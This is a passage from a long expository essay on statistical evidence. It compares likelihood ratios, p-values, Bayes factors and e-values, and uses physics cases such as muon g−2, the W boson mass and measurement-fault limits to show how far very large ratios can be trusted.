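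Misleading results are more common in the tank case than in the bell-curve case. If there are 3,000 tanks, a random capture favours 2,176 over 3,000 by 1.38 to 1 about 73% of the time. With the bell curve, the data favour the wrong prediction by at least that much only 21% of the time. An error statistician would count this as a difference in evidence, but a Bayesian would not, because either result multiplies the odds by 1.38.

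Edwards thought that people would learn what the numbers mean by using them. Hacking compared this to someone used to Fahrenheit learning what 30°C feels like by spending a summer in the south of France. Vieland (2016), in *Measurement of Statistical Evidence*, also uses temperature, but to make the opposite point. The volume of the fluid in a thermometer gives the temperature only if we also know the pressure. Vieland argues that the strength of evidence likewise depends on at least two features of the likelihoods, and proposes to find them by checking candidate measures against our intuitions about coin tosses. But people who disagree about the law of likelihood may not share those intuitions.

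Hacking wrote that no non-Bayesian argument shows that likelihood ratios from different situations are comparable, and that still seems fair. For a Bayesian, a ratio of 20 to 1 means the same thing in every experiment because it multiplies the prior odds by 20. Those who reject prior odds have not found an equally clear way to interpret it.

### The ratio and the p-value

Chugg and colleagues retell an example by the statistician John Pratt that shows how a p-value can change while the data and the likelihood ratio stay the same. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that an engineer measures the voltages of 25 electron tubes. The average is 7.8 volts, the standard deviation between tubes is 2 volts, and every reading is below 10 volts. A statistician tests the hypothesis that the true mean is 7 volts. The standard error of the average is 0.4 volts, so the average is two standard errors above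 7, and the p-value, counting only upward deviations, is 0.023.

The statistician then notices that the voltmeter can't show more than 10 volts. Any higher voltage would have registered as 10, so an average of 7.8 was harder to reach than he had assumed, and the p-value falls to about 0.01. The engineer explains that she had another meter with a higher range and would have used it for any tube that reached 10 volts, so the p-value goes back to 0.023. The next day she discovers that the other meter was broken, and the p-value falls to about 0.01 again.

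The likelihood ratio for a mean of 8 volts over a mean of 7 stays at 6.5 to 1, because the broken meter had no effect on any of the 25 readings. A frequentist can reply that a p-value describes how often a procedure would mislead us, and that measuring with a limited meter is a different procedure. This reply is consistent, but it doesn't answer the engineer's question, which was about her tubes.

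P-values have a different advantage in that they can count against a hypothesis without comparing it with a rival. Likelihoodists deny that this is possible. Zhang and Zhang point out that ten heads in a row are evidence against a fair coin if the rival is a coin with two heads, but evidence for it if the rival is a coin with two tails.

The need for a rival can be a serious limitation. Suppose a coin alternates perfectly between heads and tails for 100 tosses. The data favour a fair coin over one that lands heads 75% of the time by about 1.8 million to 1, yet no one who saw the sequence would believe that these were independent tosses of a fair coin. A p-value based on the number of alternations would reveal the problem immediately, but a likelihood ratio would reveal it only after someone had thought of a rival that predicts alternation.

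### E-values: evidence as winnings

Like a p-value, an e-value can be evidence against a single hypothesis, but it has much in common with a likelihood ratio. Chugg and colleagues explain it as the winnings from a bet. Someone who doubts that a coin is fair buys a ticket for $1 before each toss. She chooses what the ticket pays for heads and for tails, but neither payout can be negative, and the average payout must be no more than $1 if the coin is fair.

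A ticket that pays $1.50 for heads and $0.50 for tails meets these conditions. If she puts all her money into the same bet each time, 9 heads and 3 tails turn $1 into

1.5⁹ × 0.5³ = $4.81

This is the likelihood ratio of 4.8 to 1 we found earlier. If the coin were fair, she could not expect to make money, so her winnings are evidence against fairness. The 1-in-k limit applies here too, so with a fair coin she would have at most one chance in 20 of ever turning $1 into $20.

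An e-value for a hypothesis is the observed value of a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. For a composite hypothesis, which has an adjustable parameter, the average must be at most 1 for every value of that parameter. In betting terms, a bettor plays a separate game against each version of the hypothesis, using the same data, and counts only her smallest winnings. The e-value therefore doesn't count against an adjustable hypothesis merely because some of its versions fit badly.

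The bettor doesn't need to believe in a rival theory. Chugg and colleagues cite a study in which ordinary file-compression programs shortened the output of standard random number generators. Truly random bits rarely compress, so the number of bits saved is the base-2 logarithm of an e-value against randomness. If a program shortened 1,000 bits to 980, the e-value would be 2²⁰, or about a million. This would be strong evidence that the bits were not random, but not that the program's implicit probabilities describe how the generator works.

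A small e-value may provide very little evidence for a hypothesis. A $1 ticket that pays $1 whatever happens satisfies the rules and never makes any money, even if the coin has two heads. E-values therefore measure evidence against a hypothesis, and measure evidence for it only in special cases, such as a comparison between two simple hypotheses that are both serious theories.

Dividing 1 by an e-value gives a p-value, so an e-value of 20 becomes a p-value of 0.05. The reverse conversion weakens the evidence more. One valid rule divides 1 by twice the square root of the p-value, which turns a p-value of 0.01 into an e-value of only 5. It is usually better to design the bet for the problem from the start.

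Chugg and colleagues compare p-values, likelihood ratios, Bayes factors and e-values against 21 criteria taken from the rival schools of statistics. The table gives their verdicts on nine. The likelihood ratio compares two simple hypotheses, and the Bayes factor uses a prior the analyst chooses. "Some" means the criterion holds for some e-values but not all.

| Criterion | P-value | Likelihood ratio | Bayes factor | E-value |
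|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not depend on the analyst | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Means the same at any sample size | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Favours the true hypothesis as data accumulate | No | Yes | Yes | Some |
| Can count against a single hypothesis | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Limits how often evidence misleads | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Handles adjustable parameters | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
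| Can combine results whose dependence is unknown | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Obeys the likelihood principle | No | Yes | Yes | Some, partly |
| Ignores what the experimenter would have done with other data | No | Yes | Yes | Some, partly |

Chugg and colleagues conclude that no e-value meets all 21 criteria, but that each criterion is met at least partly by at least one e-value. They also conclude that e-values meet the most criteria among measures that can handle composite hypotheses. A simple count of their full table does not support this second conclusion, since the Bayes factor fully meets 14 criteria and e-values in general fully meet 12. E-values come out ahead only if we also require a measure to limit how often the evidence misleads before we count it as meeting any of the six criteria about combining, extending and stopping experiments. The Bayes factor then meets only 8. Chugg and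 colleagues warn against using the list as a scorecard, since the criteria are not equally important.

The likelihood ratio between two simple hypotheses meets 16 criteria, more than any other measure in the table, while p-values meet 8. It fails the others mostly because it requires exactly two hypotheses with no adjustable parameters. When an experiment compares two such hypotheses, as the 1919 eclipse observations did, the ratio has the best claim to measure the strength of the evidence. Most experiments don't, and every replacement for the ratio then requires a further choice.

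For an e-value, that choice is how to bet. The bettor who backed a coin that lands heads 75% of the time turned $1 into $4.81. With the same 12 tosses, she would have ended with $1.59 if she had backed a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and with less than a cent if she had backed one that lands tails 75% of the time. All three bets are valid, so she must choose one before the first toss.

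## How far a very large ratio can be trusted

A likelihood ratio between two simple hypotheses is only as reliable as the two probabilities in it. If measurement errors follow a bell curve, a theory that predicts the measured value exactly is favoured by about 10²⁰ to 1 over one that is off by 9.6 sigma. On that curve, an error of at least 9.6 sigma should happen about once in 10²¹ readings, and nobody has taken nearly enough readings to check. Ten thousand readings test the curve only to about four sigma, and beyond that we are extrapolating.

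The ratio also depends on every auxiliary assumption. Someone may have left a cable loose, used the wrong temperature in a correction or miscalculated what the theory predicts. The chance of such a fault may be small, but it is very unlikely to be as small as 10⁻²⁰.

### The limit set by possible faults

We can include this chance in the likelihoods. Suppose that theory A predicts the measured value exactly and theory B's prediction is z sigma away. Whichever theory is true, there is a probability e that the measurement has an unnoticed fault, and a faulty reading is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range R sigma wide. In units of sigma, the density of the reading under theory B is

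f(x | B) = (1 − e) · exp(−z²/2) / √(2π) + e/R

The first term covers sound measurements and shrinks very fast as z grows. The second covers faulty ones and does not depend on z, so the density can't fall below e/R however far the reading is from theory B's prediction. Under theory A, z is zero and the density is (1 − e)/√(2π) + e/R. Dividing this by e/R gives the limit:

likelihood ratio, A over B < 1 + (1 − e)R / (e√(2π)), or about 0.4R/e when e is small

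With a 1% chance of a fault and a range of 100 sigma, the ratio cannot exceed about 4,000 to 1.

| Discrepancy of theory B | No faults | 1% chance of a fault | 0.1% chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 sigma | 90 to 1 | 88 to 1 | 90 to 1 |
| 4 sigma | 3,000 to 1 | 1,700 to 1 | 2,800 to 1 |
| 5 sigma | 270,000 to 1 | 3,900 to 1 | 35,000 to 1 |
| 6 sigma | 66 million to 1 | 4,000 to 1 | 40,000 to 1 |
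| 10 sigma | 5 × 10²¹ to 1 | 4,000 to 1 | 40,000 to 1 |

Allowing for possible faults hardly changes the ratio at three sigma, but at ten sigma it divides the ratio by about 10¹⁸. With e at 1%, the two terms in the formula are equal at 4.1 sigma. If theory B is true and the reading is further than that from its prediction, a fault is a more probable explanation than chance. The same allowance reduces the ratio from the 4-inch telescope at Sobral from 80 million to 1 to about 1,700 to 1, and the ratio for Mercury's orbit from 10⁹⁴ to 1 to about 3,200 to 1.

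Both e and R are guesses, but the limit changes only in proportion to them. A ratio of 10²⁰ could be trusted only if the chance of a fault were below about 4 in 10¹⁹, and no experimenter could justify such confidence.

Taking more readings with the same instrument raises the limit slowly. A hundred times as many readings make sigma ten times smaller, so the same range of possible faults is 1,000 sigma wide and the limit rises from 4,000 to 40,000. A second experiment raises the limit much more if its faults are independent of the first's, because the two limits of 4,000 multiply to give about 16 million. Six such experiments could raise it above 10²⁰.

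The second experiment needs a different method as well as a different team. If there is one chance in 1,000 that the two experiments share a fault that shifts both readings equally, the limit falls from 16 million to about 55,000. Relying on the same reference value could cause such a fault. OPERA's repeat with shorter proton bursts was open to a shared fault because it used the same clocks.

Measuring something more complicated than one number can also raise the limit for a single experiment. *What Makes A Discovery* (2023) contrasts a single rate that is five sigma from its predicted value with a result that includes several kinds of event, a distribution or an image. A fault can easily shift one number but is much less likely to reproduce a whole pattern that a theory predicts. The faulty results are spread over many more possibilities, which has the same effect in the formula as a larger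 R.

Without such support, even a large discrepancy can persuade very few physicists. In the DAMA experiment in Italy, the event rate rises and falls over the year with a significance of 8.9 sigma, which gives a best-case ratio of about 10¹⁷ to 1 against a constant rate. Yet *What Makes A Discovery* reports that very few physicists think the detector is registering dark matter. A seasonal effect on the equipment could also make the rate vary, and the ratio is not evidence against that explanation.

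### How often measurements miss by many sigma

We can check the 1% against past results. For *Not Normal*, Bailey (2017) collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, nuclear physics, particle physics and comparisons between laboratories. He divided the difference between every pair of measurements of the same quantity by their combined uncertainty, which doesn't require knowing the true value. The table shows the share of pairs that disagreed by more than each number of sigmas, and includes a small extra set of fundamental constants.

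| Measurements | Over 3 sigma | Over 5 sigma | Over 10 sigma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from a bell curve | 0.27% | 0.00006% | about 10⁻²¹% |
| Medicine | 7.4% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Particle physics | 7.5% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 8.2% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| Fundamental constants | 14% | 7.8% | 2.9% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 23% | 12% | 4.2% |

Five-sigma disagreements between laboratories were about 200,000 times as common as a bell curve predicts. Since either measurement in a pair may be the faulty one, the chance that a single measurement is faulty is roughly half the figure in the table. A 1% chance of a serious fault is therefore about right for medicine and particle physics, but too low for measurements of the fundamental constants.

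Understating every sigma by the same factor would not produce these figures. For 12% of the laboratory comparisons to differ by more than five sigma, the true sigmas would have to be 3.2 times the stated ones. Only 0.2% would then differ by more than ten sigma, but 4.2% did. Selective publication does not explain the figures either, because the laboratories did not know the expected answer or one another's results. Old, crude measurements do not explain them, since 93% of the laboratory data were less than 16 years old.

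Careful work reduces the problem. Bailey found much better agreement among six leading national laboratories when they measured physical standards such as length and mass. Even there, he expects about 0.1% of results to be off by more than five sigma, which is over a thousand times the bell-curve rate. The same laboratories did far worse when they measured chemicals, such as mercury in salmon. He also warns that his figures may be too low, because measurements that share a method can agree and all be wrong.

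Some of the faults took years to find. In 1996 Germany's national metrology institute published a value for Newton's gravitational constant that was 50 sigma from the accepted one. By the bell-curve formula, that is a ratio of about 10⁵⁴³ to 1. After eight years the institute traced the error to a plausible but wrong assumption about one electrical component. At the American standards institute, a ring that held samples in place slipped slowly for 35 years and spoiled several measurements of radioactive half-lives. The fault can also be in a theoretical calculation. The recommended value of the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, moved by 6.5 sigma between 2006 and 2010 because of a mistake in calculating the electron's magnetism.

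Metrologists use the term "dark uncertainty" for errors that nobody has listed. *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value for the Newtonian Constant* (2019) describes it as the part of the uncertainty that we notice only by comparing independent results. If the values scatter much more than their stated uncertainties allow, either the experiments are measuring different things or those uncertainties leave out some source of error.

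Later studies have looked for the same problem in astronomy. *Hubble tensions* (2022) compared 163 measurements of the Hubble constant, the rate at which the universe is expanding, with their weighted average. It found that 11.7% were more than three sigma away, compared with the 0.27% expected on a bell curve. *Underestimation of Hubble constant error bars* (2024) uses this record to reinterpret a 4.4 sigma disagreement between methods of measuring the constant. The chance of such a disagreement is about 1 in 90,000 on a bell curve, but 1 in 28 on the historical record. That correction may be too severe, because it assumes that today's astronomers understate their errors as often as their predecessors did.

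*Evidence for possible systematic underestimation of uncertainties in extragalactic distances* (2021) reports that 25.55% of paired distance measurements to the same galaxies differ by more than two sigma, against an expected 4.55%. This comparison seems to exaggerate the excess, because it appears to divide each difference by the uncertainty of only one measurement. The difference between two equally uncertain measurements has a sigma √2 times as large. With that sigma, the expected share is about 16%, which leaves a much smaller excess.

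The newest evidence is more favourable to experimenters. Sahin and Özcan (2026), in *An Updated Meta-Analysis of LHC Exotic Physics Results*, examined 55 publications from ATLAS and CMS, the two largest experiments at the Large Hadron Collider. For CMS, 66.1% of the observed points were within the one-sigma bands and 95.3% within the two-sigma bands, almost exactly as expected. For ATLAS, 99.2% were within two sigma, more than expected, which may mean that the stated uncertainties were too large. These results suggest that large modern collaborations estimate ordinary errors well. But the bands extend only to two sigma, and a fault that affects one result in a hundred would hardly change the percentages.

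### Heavier tails and uncertain uncertainties

Our simple model spreads faults evenly over 100 sigma, although small faults are surely more common than large ones. It is more realistic to treat the stated sigma as an estimate that may be wrong. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it is right, a 9% chance that the true sigma is three times as large and a 1% chance that it is ten times as large. We calculate the density of the reading for each possibility and average the three densities with these weights. The best-case ratio against a theory that is five sigma off falls from 270,000 to about 110, and at ten sigma it falls from 5 × 10²¹ to about 1,300.

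If we average over a continuous range of possible sigmas, one convenient choice of weights gives Student's t-distribution. Its density at z sigma from the centre is proportional to

(1 + z²/ν)^(−(ν + 1)/2)

The parameter ν (nu) is called the degrees of freedom. A small ν gives heavy tails, meaning large errors are frequent, and the distribution approaches a bell curve as ν grows. The best-case ratio against a theory is (1 + z²/ν)^((ν + 1)/2).

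| Discrepancy | Bell curve | Student's t, ν = 10 | Student's t, ν = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 sigma | 7.4 to 1 | 6.4 to 1 | 5.4 to 1 |
| 3 sigma | 90 to 1 | 34 to 1 | 16 to 1 |
| 5 sigma | 270,000 to 1 | 980 to 1 | 87 to 1 |
| 10 sigma | 5 × 10²¹ to 1 | 530,000 to 1 | 1,200 to 1 |

Bailey found that Student's t fitted his data far better than the other curves he tried. A ν of about 10 describes the physical standards measured by the six national laboratories. For individual measurements in whole fields, his estimates of ν range from about 1.5 for the laboratory comparisons to 2.9 for the properties of long-lived particles, so the last column is not especially pessimistic. When ν is 3, the ratio has no fixed limit, but reaching 10²⁰ would take a discrepancy of about 170,000 sigma.

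Student's t is familiar to statisticians because it describes the average of a few readings when we have to estimate sigma from those same readings. That doesn't explain Bailey's result, since most of his measurements used far too many readings to give such a small ν. He proposes that it comes from the way researchers look for faults. They change the conditions of an experiment and see whether the answer changes, which catches large faults more reliably than small ones. If the sizes of possible faults follow a power law with exponent α, as failures of power grids and spacecraft do, the surviving errors closely follow a t-distribution with

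ν = N − 1 + α

where N is the number of independent checks. A ν of 2 or 3 would mean that most measurements have passed only a few checks that were really independent. The model fits the data and seems plausible, but the power law for the sizes of faults is an assumption.

Heavier tails also change how we treat a reading that fits neither theory. Suppose the two theories' predictions are five sigma apart, and the reading is 10 sigma from A's and 15 from B's. The bell curve gives a ratio of about 10²⁷ to 1 in favour of A, even though A's prediction is also very far from the reading. With ν at 3, the ratio is 4.9 to 1, which is much more in line with the reaction of an experimenter, who would suspect the instrument.

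### The muon's magnetism

An error in calculating a prediction can have the same effect as an error in the measurement. The muon is a short-lived particle like the electron but about 200 times as heavy. It acts like a tiny magnet, whose strength physicists describe by a number called g. In the simplest quantum theory, g is exactly 2. In the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces, other particles appear and vanish around the muon and raise g by about 0.1%. Undiscovered particles would also change g, so physicists compare the measured value of a = (g − 2)/2, called the anomaly, with the value calculated from the Standard Model.

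At Fermilab, a team stored muons in a magnetic ring and measured how quickly their magnetic direction turned relative to their direction of travel. *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2025) describes strong safeguards against wishful thinking. Five groups analysed the data separately, each with an unknown offset in its results, and physicists outside the team kept a further offset secret until the analysis was finished. The result agreed with an earlier experiment at Brookhaven, although Fermilab had reused the Brookhaven ring. Combined, the two experiments give a muon magnetic anomaly of 116,592,071.5 ± 14.5, in units of 10⁻¹¹.

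The Muon g−2 Theory Initiative, an international group of theorists, published one Standard Model prediction in 2020 and another in 2025.

| Prediction | Value (10⁻¹¹) | Distance from measurement | Best-case ratio against the Standard Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 116,591,810 ± 43 | 5.8 sigma | 16 million to 1 |
| 2025 | 116,592,033 ± 62 | 0.6 sigma | 1.2 to 1 |

The rival in the last column adds to the Standard Model an unknown particle whose effect makes the prediction match the measurement exactly. The rival's prediction is as uncertain as the Standard Model's, so the ratio is again exp(z²/2).

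The prediction rose by 223 units, more than five times the uncertainty stated in 2020. Most of the change came from one part of the calculation, in which a photon near the muon briefly turns into particles made of quarks. Gorringe (2026) explains that this effect is too complicated for the methods that work for electrons and photons. In 2020 theorists calculated it from measurements of how often colliding electrons and positrons turn into such particles, and got 6,931 ± 40. In 2025 they used lattice calculations, in which a supercomputer solves the theory of quarks on a grid of points in space and time, and got 7,132 ± 61.

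The two values differ by only 2.8 sigma, which many physicists would not find alarming. But replacing the 2020 value with the 2025 value removed a discrepancy of 5.8 sigma with the measurement. Suppose a theorist had proposed a new particle in 2020 and adjusted its effect to fill the gap of 261.5 units. The measurement favours this proposal over the Standard Model by 16 million to 1 if we use the 2020 calculation. With the 2025 calculation, the same proposal predicts too large a value, and the measurement favours the Standard Model by about 380 to 1.

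The conflict between the two ways of calculating remains. Gorringe reports that five electron–positron experiments each have a claimed precision better than 1% for the most important process, yet their results differ by a few percent at some energies. The largest outlier is CMD-3, an experiment in Novosibirsk whose result came out after the 2020 prediction. Its rate is higher than the others, which moves the prediction towards the measured anomaly. The 2025 report did not average the results because they differed too much. If CMD-3 is right, the older experiments share a fault or have several separate ones, but nobody has identified any.

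Several groups have independently checked parts of the lattice calculation and agree. This makes a simple mistake unlikely, though they all use the same general method. *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026) says that physicists must resolve the conflict before they can firmly compare the measurement with theory. The measurement is 4.3 times as precise as the 2025 prediction, so the theoretical uncertainty could still hide a modest effect from new particles.

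### The mass of the W boson

Measurements of the mass of the W boson, which carries the weak nuclear force, disagree with each other. The Standard Model relates this mass to other well-measured quantities and predicts 80,353 ± 6 MeV (million electronvolts, a unit of mass for particles). In 2022 the CDF team reported 80,433.5 ± 9.4 MeV, using data from the Tevatron collider at Fermilab. The difference is 7.2 sigma, which gives a best-case ratio of about 200 billion to 1 against the Standard Model.

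Two years later the CMS team at the Large Hadron Collider, in *High-precision measurement of the W boson mass with the CMS experiment* (2024), reported a mass of 80,360.2 ± 9.9 MeV, only 0.6 sigma from the prediction. The CDF and CMS values differ by 5.4 sigma if their errors are independent. That difference would be a one-sigma fluctuation if each experiment had an extra error of about 51 MeV, five times the error it reported.

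*Radiative corrections to the S,T,U parameters* (Rehman, Iqbal and colleagues, 2025) quotes a test of whether the measurements of the W's mass agree. If they agree, the probability of a disagreement at least as large as the one observed is 0.5% with CDF included and 91% without it. The usual average therefore leaves CDF out. It is 80,369.2 ± 13.3 MeV, not counting the newer CMS result.

The ratio here depends heavily on the choice of error curve. The next table compares the Standard Model with a rival that predicts CDF's value. For simplicity, it treats both predictions as exact and the three results as independent.

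| Data | Bell curve | Student's t, ν = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| CDF | 8 × 10¹⁵ to 1 for the rival | 650 to 1 for the rival |
| CMS | 6 × 10¹¹ to 1 for the Standard Model | 270 to 1 for the Standard Model |
| Average of older results without CDF | 57,000 to 1 for the Standard Model | 35 to 1 for the Standard Model |
| All three | 4 to 1 for the Standard Model | 14 to 1 for the Standard Model |

The bell curve gives CDF far more weight than CMS because CDF's stated uncertainty is slightly smaller and its result is slightly farther from the losing prediction. Student's t gives the two results more similar weights, so the older results have more influence.

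The bell curve gives an even more misleading ratio for a compromise between the results. A mass of about 80,393 MeV fits all three best, and under the bell curve the data favour it over the Standard Model by nearly 2 billion to 1. Allowing for the 6 MeV uncertainty in the predictions lowers this to about 50,000 to 1. Yet that mass is 4.4 sigma from CDF's value and 3.3 sigma from CMS's, so both experiments would have to be badly wrong for it to be correct. With exact predictions and ν = 3, the data favour the Standard Model over the compromise by about 2 to 1.

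Nobody knows why CDF's value is so high. A W boson often decays into a neutrino and an electron or muon, and the neutrino escapes undetected. *Status of the W boson mass* (Bozzi and Schott, 2025) explains that physicists at these colliders simulate the visible particles for many possible masses and look for the closest match to the data. The measured mass depends on how well they have calibrated the detector and how well they understand W boson production, including the bosons' sideways motion and the distribution of quarks inside the proton.

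A simple error in CDF's energy scale seems unlikely. It would have to be about 0.1% to account for the difference from the Standard Model, and the team puts the scale's uncertainty at 0.007%. The same error would have shifted CDF's measured mass of the Z boson, a related particle, by about 90 MeV. Bozzi and Schott report that CDF's Z mass of 91,192.0 ± 7.5 MeV agrees well with the much more precise value from an earlier collider. But a Z can decay into two visible particles, so this check does not test everything that matters for a decay in which one particle is an unseen neutrino.

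The CMS team tested that step by measuring the Z's mass as if one of its two muons were invisible, and got the right answer. Its analysis also relied less than earlier ones on Z bosons to predict the W's sideways motion. Both are good reasons to trust the CMS result, but neither identifies a specific error in CDF's.

This makes excluding CDF harder to defend than Dyson's decision to set aside the 1919 astrographic plates. Dyson knew the telescope had gone out of focus, whereas the main reason for excluding CDF is that it disagrees. Keeping CDF can also reflect a preference. Rehman and colleagues keep its value in their study of a theory with new particles, and explain that excluding it would leave little or no room for departures from the Standard Model.

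## Why a negligible theory is not a refuted one

A result refutes a theory by contradiction only if the theory makes that result impossible, giving it a likelihood of zero. Any larger likelihood leaves the theory possible. The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so if both are above zero, the posterior odds are too. For example, a theory that starts at even odds and faces a likelihood ratio of 10²⁰ to 1 against it ends at odds of 1 to 10²⁰, which are negligible but not zero.

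To refute a theory by logic, we argue that if it were true we would see a certain result, and that we don't see it. The argument is valid, but it needs certainty about both premises, and measurements don't provide that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an experiment that measures the gravitational attraction between two masses from the twist of a quartz fibre. Newton's theory predicts one exact force, but if the instrument's errors follow a bell curve, every possible reading has a nonzero probability density under Newton's theory and under each of its rivals. Even ten standard deviations from the prediction, the density is about 2 × 10⁻²² of its value at the centre.

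Sometimes a likelihood of zero only means that someone forgot a possibility. Aristotle gave a probability of 20% to each reading from 0 to 4 seconds, which left 0% for any other reading. A reading of 7 would have refuted his theory as he stated it, but it would hardly have shown that heavy things do not seek the centre of the Earth. Galileo's theory would have survived the same reading, because he had kept about 1% for surprises such as a broken watch.

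### Priors of zero and one

A theory with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, since zero times any likelihood ratio is zero. A prior of one can't change either, because it leaves zero for every rival. Dennis Lindley therefore advised against giving either value to anything except logical truths and contradictions. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible you may be mistaken". Lindley's example was the theory that the Moon is made of green cheese. We can give it a probability of one in a million, but if we give it zero, even samples of the cheese brought back by astronauts could not raise it.

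Gelman and Shalizi (2010) point out in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that Bayes' rule can give a theory a positive probability today only if scientists always gave it one, even before anybody had stated it. They call this awkward consequence "a truly remarkable form of Platonism". A Bayesian can reply by reserving some probability for theories nobody has thought of, and giving part of it to a new theory when someone proposes one. That seems sensible, but Bayes' rule doesn't determine how much to give.

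### Popper's rule for improbable results

The philosopher Karl Popper held that scientists can never verify a general theory, but that a single counterexample can falsify it. He considered a theory scientific only if some observation could contradict it. In 1934 he described a difficulty for this view. If a coin we thought was fair landed heads 100 times in a row, in practice we would stop believing it was fair. But a fair coin has about one chance in 10³⁰ of doing this, so we should expect it to happen in a long enough series of tosses. No finite series of tosses contradicts the hypothesis that the coin is fair, so by Popper's own standard the probability statements used throughout physics would be unscientific.

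He also showed that scientists who used such statements without restraint could "explain" any regularity as the result of chance. Suppose that particles move entirely at random. There is a minute probability that, for a while, they will all happen to move as the law of gravity requires. If the universe lasts long enough, such a period becomes almost certain to occur, and we could claim to be living in it.

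Popper's answer was a rule of method that scientists should never explain an effect they can reproduce at will as a series of accidents. If a hypothesis makes such an effect extremely improbable, they should treat the effect as forbidden and the hypothesis as falsified in practice. The rule does not apply to a single freak event. A physicist who once saw all the air in a flask gather in one half could not make it happen again, and so could never rule out a mistake.

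The rule sets no exact limit below which a probability counts as negligible, but Popper argued that the choice of limit hardly matters for large-scale effects. Suppose a measured quantity depends on 10²⁰ independent events, each as random as a coin toss. If we ignore chances below one in a thousand, the proportion of heads must lie within 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ of one half. If we ignore only chances below one in a trillion, the margin grows to 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Making the limit a billion times smaller only slightly more than doubles the margin, and ordinary instruments could not detect a deviation of either size. The choice of limit matters much more with a few dozen tosses, so Popper's argument is less useful there.

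### How small is negligible?

In a popular book of 1943, the French mathematician Émile Borel proposed that people should treat sufficiently improbable events as impossible, with a limit that depends on the scale of the question. For one person he chose one in a million, which was roughly a Parisian's daily risk of dying in a traffic accident at the time, and people still went out. For humanity as a whole he divided that limit by a billion. The last column gives the discrepancy whose p-value on a bell curve equals each probability.

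| Scale | Negligible probability | Equivalent discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 10⁻⁶ | 4.9 sigma |
| Terrestrial | 10⁻¹⁵ | 8.0 sigma |
| Cosmic | 10⁻⁵⁰ | 15 sigma |

These limits make sense only for events chosen beforehand. Any exact sequence of 100 coin tosses has a probability far below the terrestrial limit, yet every run of 100 tosses produces one. The limits also apply only to chance, not to mistakes such as the one that put Germany's value for the gravitational constant 50 sigma from the accepted one. When a result falls beyond Borel's limits, we can therefore conclude that chance alone did not produce it, but we still have to find out whether the theory or something else was at fault.

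Whether we can neglect a theory also depends on what we would lose by being wrong. Suppose a precaution costs $10,000 and would be useful only if an unlikely theory were true. If it would then save $1 million, it is worth taking only when the theory's probability exceeds 1%. If it would save $100 billion, that threshold falls to one in ten million. A theory with a probability of one in a million is therefore negligible in the first case but not in the second.

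The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid such judgements, because they must decide how much evidence is enough. He thought they should demand more evidence before accepting that a drug is free of a poison than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists don't have to accept or reject anything, because they can report probabilities and leave the decision to whoever bears the consequences. Jeffrey's reply seems right for published odds, though a physicist still has to decide which theories are worth a year's work.

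### Which assumption is to blame?

Even data that flatly contradicted a theory's prediction would not show that the theory was false, because the prediction also depends on auxiliary assumptions. If the prediction fails, either the theory or at least one of those assumptions is false, and we can't tell which by logic alone. The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point in 1906, and the American philosopher W. V. Quine later argued that we could keep any statement if we were willing to change enough of the others.

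When an experiment contradicts a theory, physicists often blame the experiment. In 1925 the American physicist Dayton Miller reported that light travels at slightly different speeds in different directions, and presented this as a refutation of Einstein's theory of relativity. Physics World's *Finding the flaw in falsifiability* recounts that his audience at the American Physical Society was not persuaded, because hundreds of other experiments had found no difference. Thirty years later a reanalysis traced most of Miller's effect to temperature changes around the apparatus.

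In 1979 the philosopher Jon Dorling proposed using Bayes' rule to judge whether scientists who keep a theory despite contrary evidence are being reasonable or just stubborn. Jeffrey's *Methodology* sets out several of his examples from an unpublished paper of 1982, including one about the Moon. Ancient eclipse records show that the Moon has gradually sped up in relation to the length of the day. In 1787 Pierre-Simon Laplace seemed to derive the whole acceleration from Newton's theory, and astronomers celebrated. In 1853 John Couch Adams found an error in the derivation and showed that, done correctly, it gave only about half of the observed value. Astronomers kept Newton's theory and gave up the assumption that tidal friction, which slows the Earth's rotation, was too weak to matter.

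Dorling gave Newton's theory a prior probability of 90% and the assumption of negligible friction 60%, and treated the two as independent. If both were true, the observed acceleration would be impossible. If friction mattered, he took the acceleration to be equally probable whether or not Newton was right. If Newton was wrong and friction was negligible, he made the acceleration 50 times less probable than if friction mattered, because few rival theories would have produced it by themselves.

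| Newton's theory | Friction negligible? | Prior | Relative likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Yes | 54% | 0 | 0% |
| True | No | 36% | 1 | 89.7% |
| False | Yes | 6% | 1/50 | 0.3% |
| False | No | 4% | 1 | 10.0% |

To get the last column, we multiply each prior by its likelihood and divide by the total. Under this rule, the failed prediction lowers the probability of Newton's theory only from 90% to 89.7%, but lowers the probability of the assumption about friction from 60% to 0.3%.

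Dorling admitted that his numbers were "merely representative surrogates for informal qualitative judgments", but thought his conclusions would hold under reasonable changes to them. We can check this by swapping the two priors, removing the factor of 50, or doing both.

| Prior for Newton | Prior for negligible friction | Relative likelihood if only Newton is wrong | Newton afterwards | Negligible friction afterwards |
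|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 1/50 | 89.7% | 0.3% |
| 60% | 90% | 1/50 | 56% | 7% |
| 90% | 60% | 1 | 78% | 13% |
| 60% | 90% | 1 | 13% | 78% |

The conclusion holds if either change is made, but not if both are. The factor of 50 affects the result most, and it is the hardest number to defend because it is a guess about theories of gravity that nobody had written down. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because tidal friction comes from the Moon's pull on the oceans, and the astronomers who judged it negligible relied on Newton's theory to do so.

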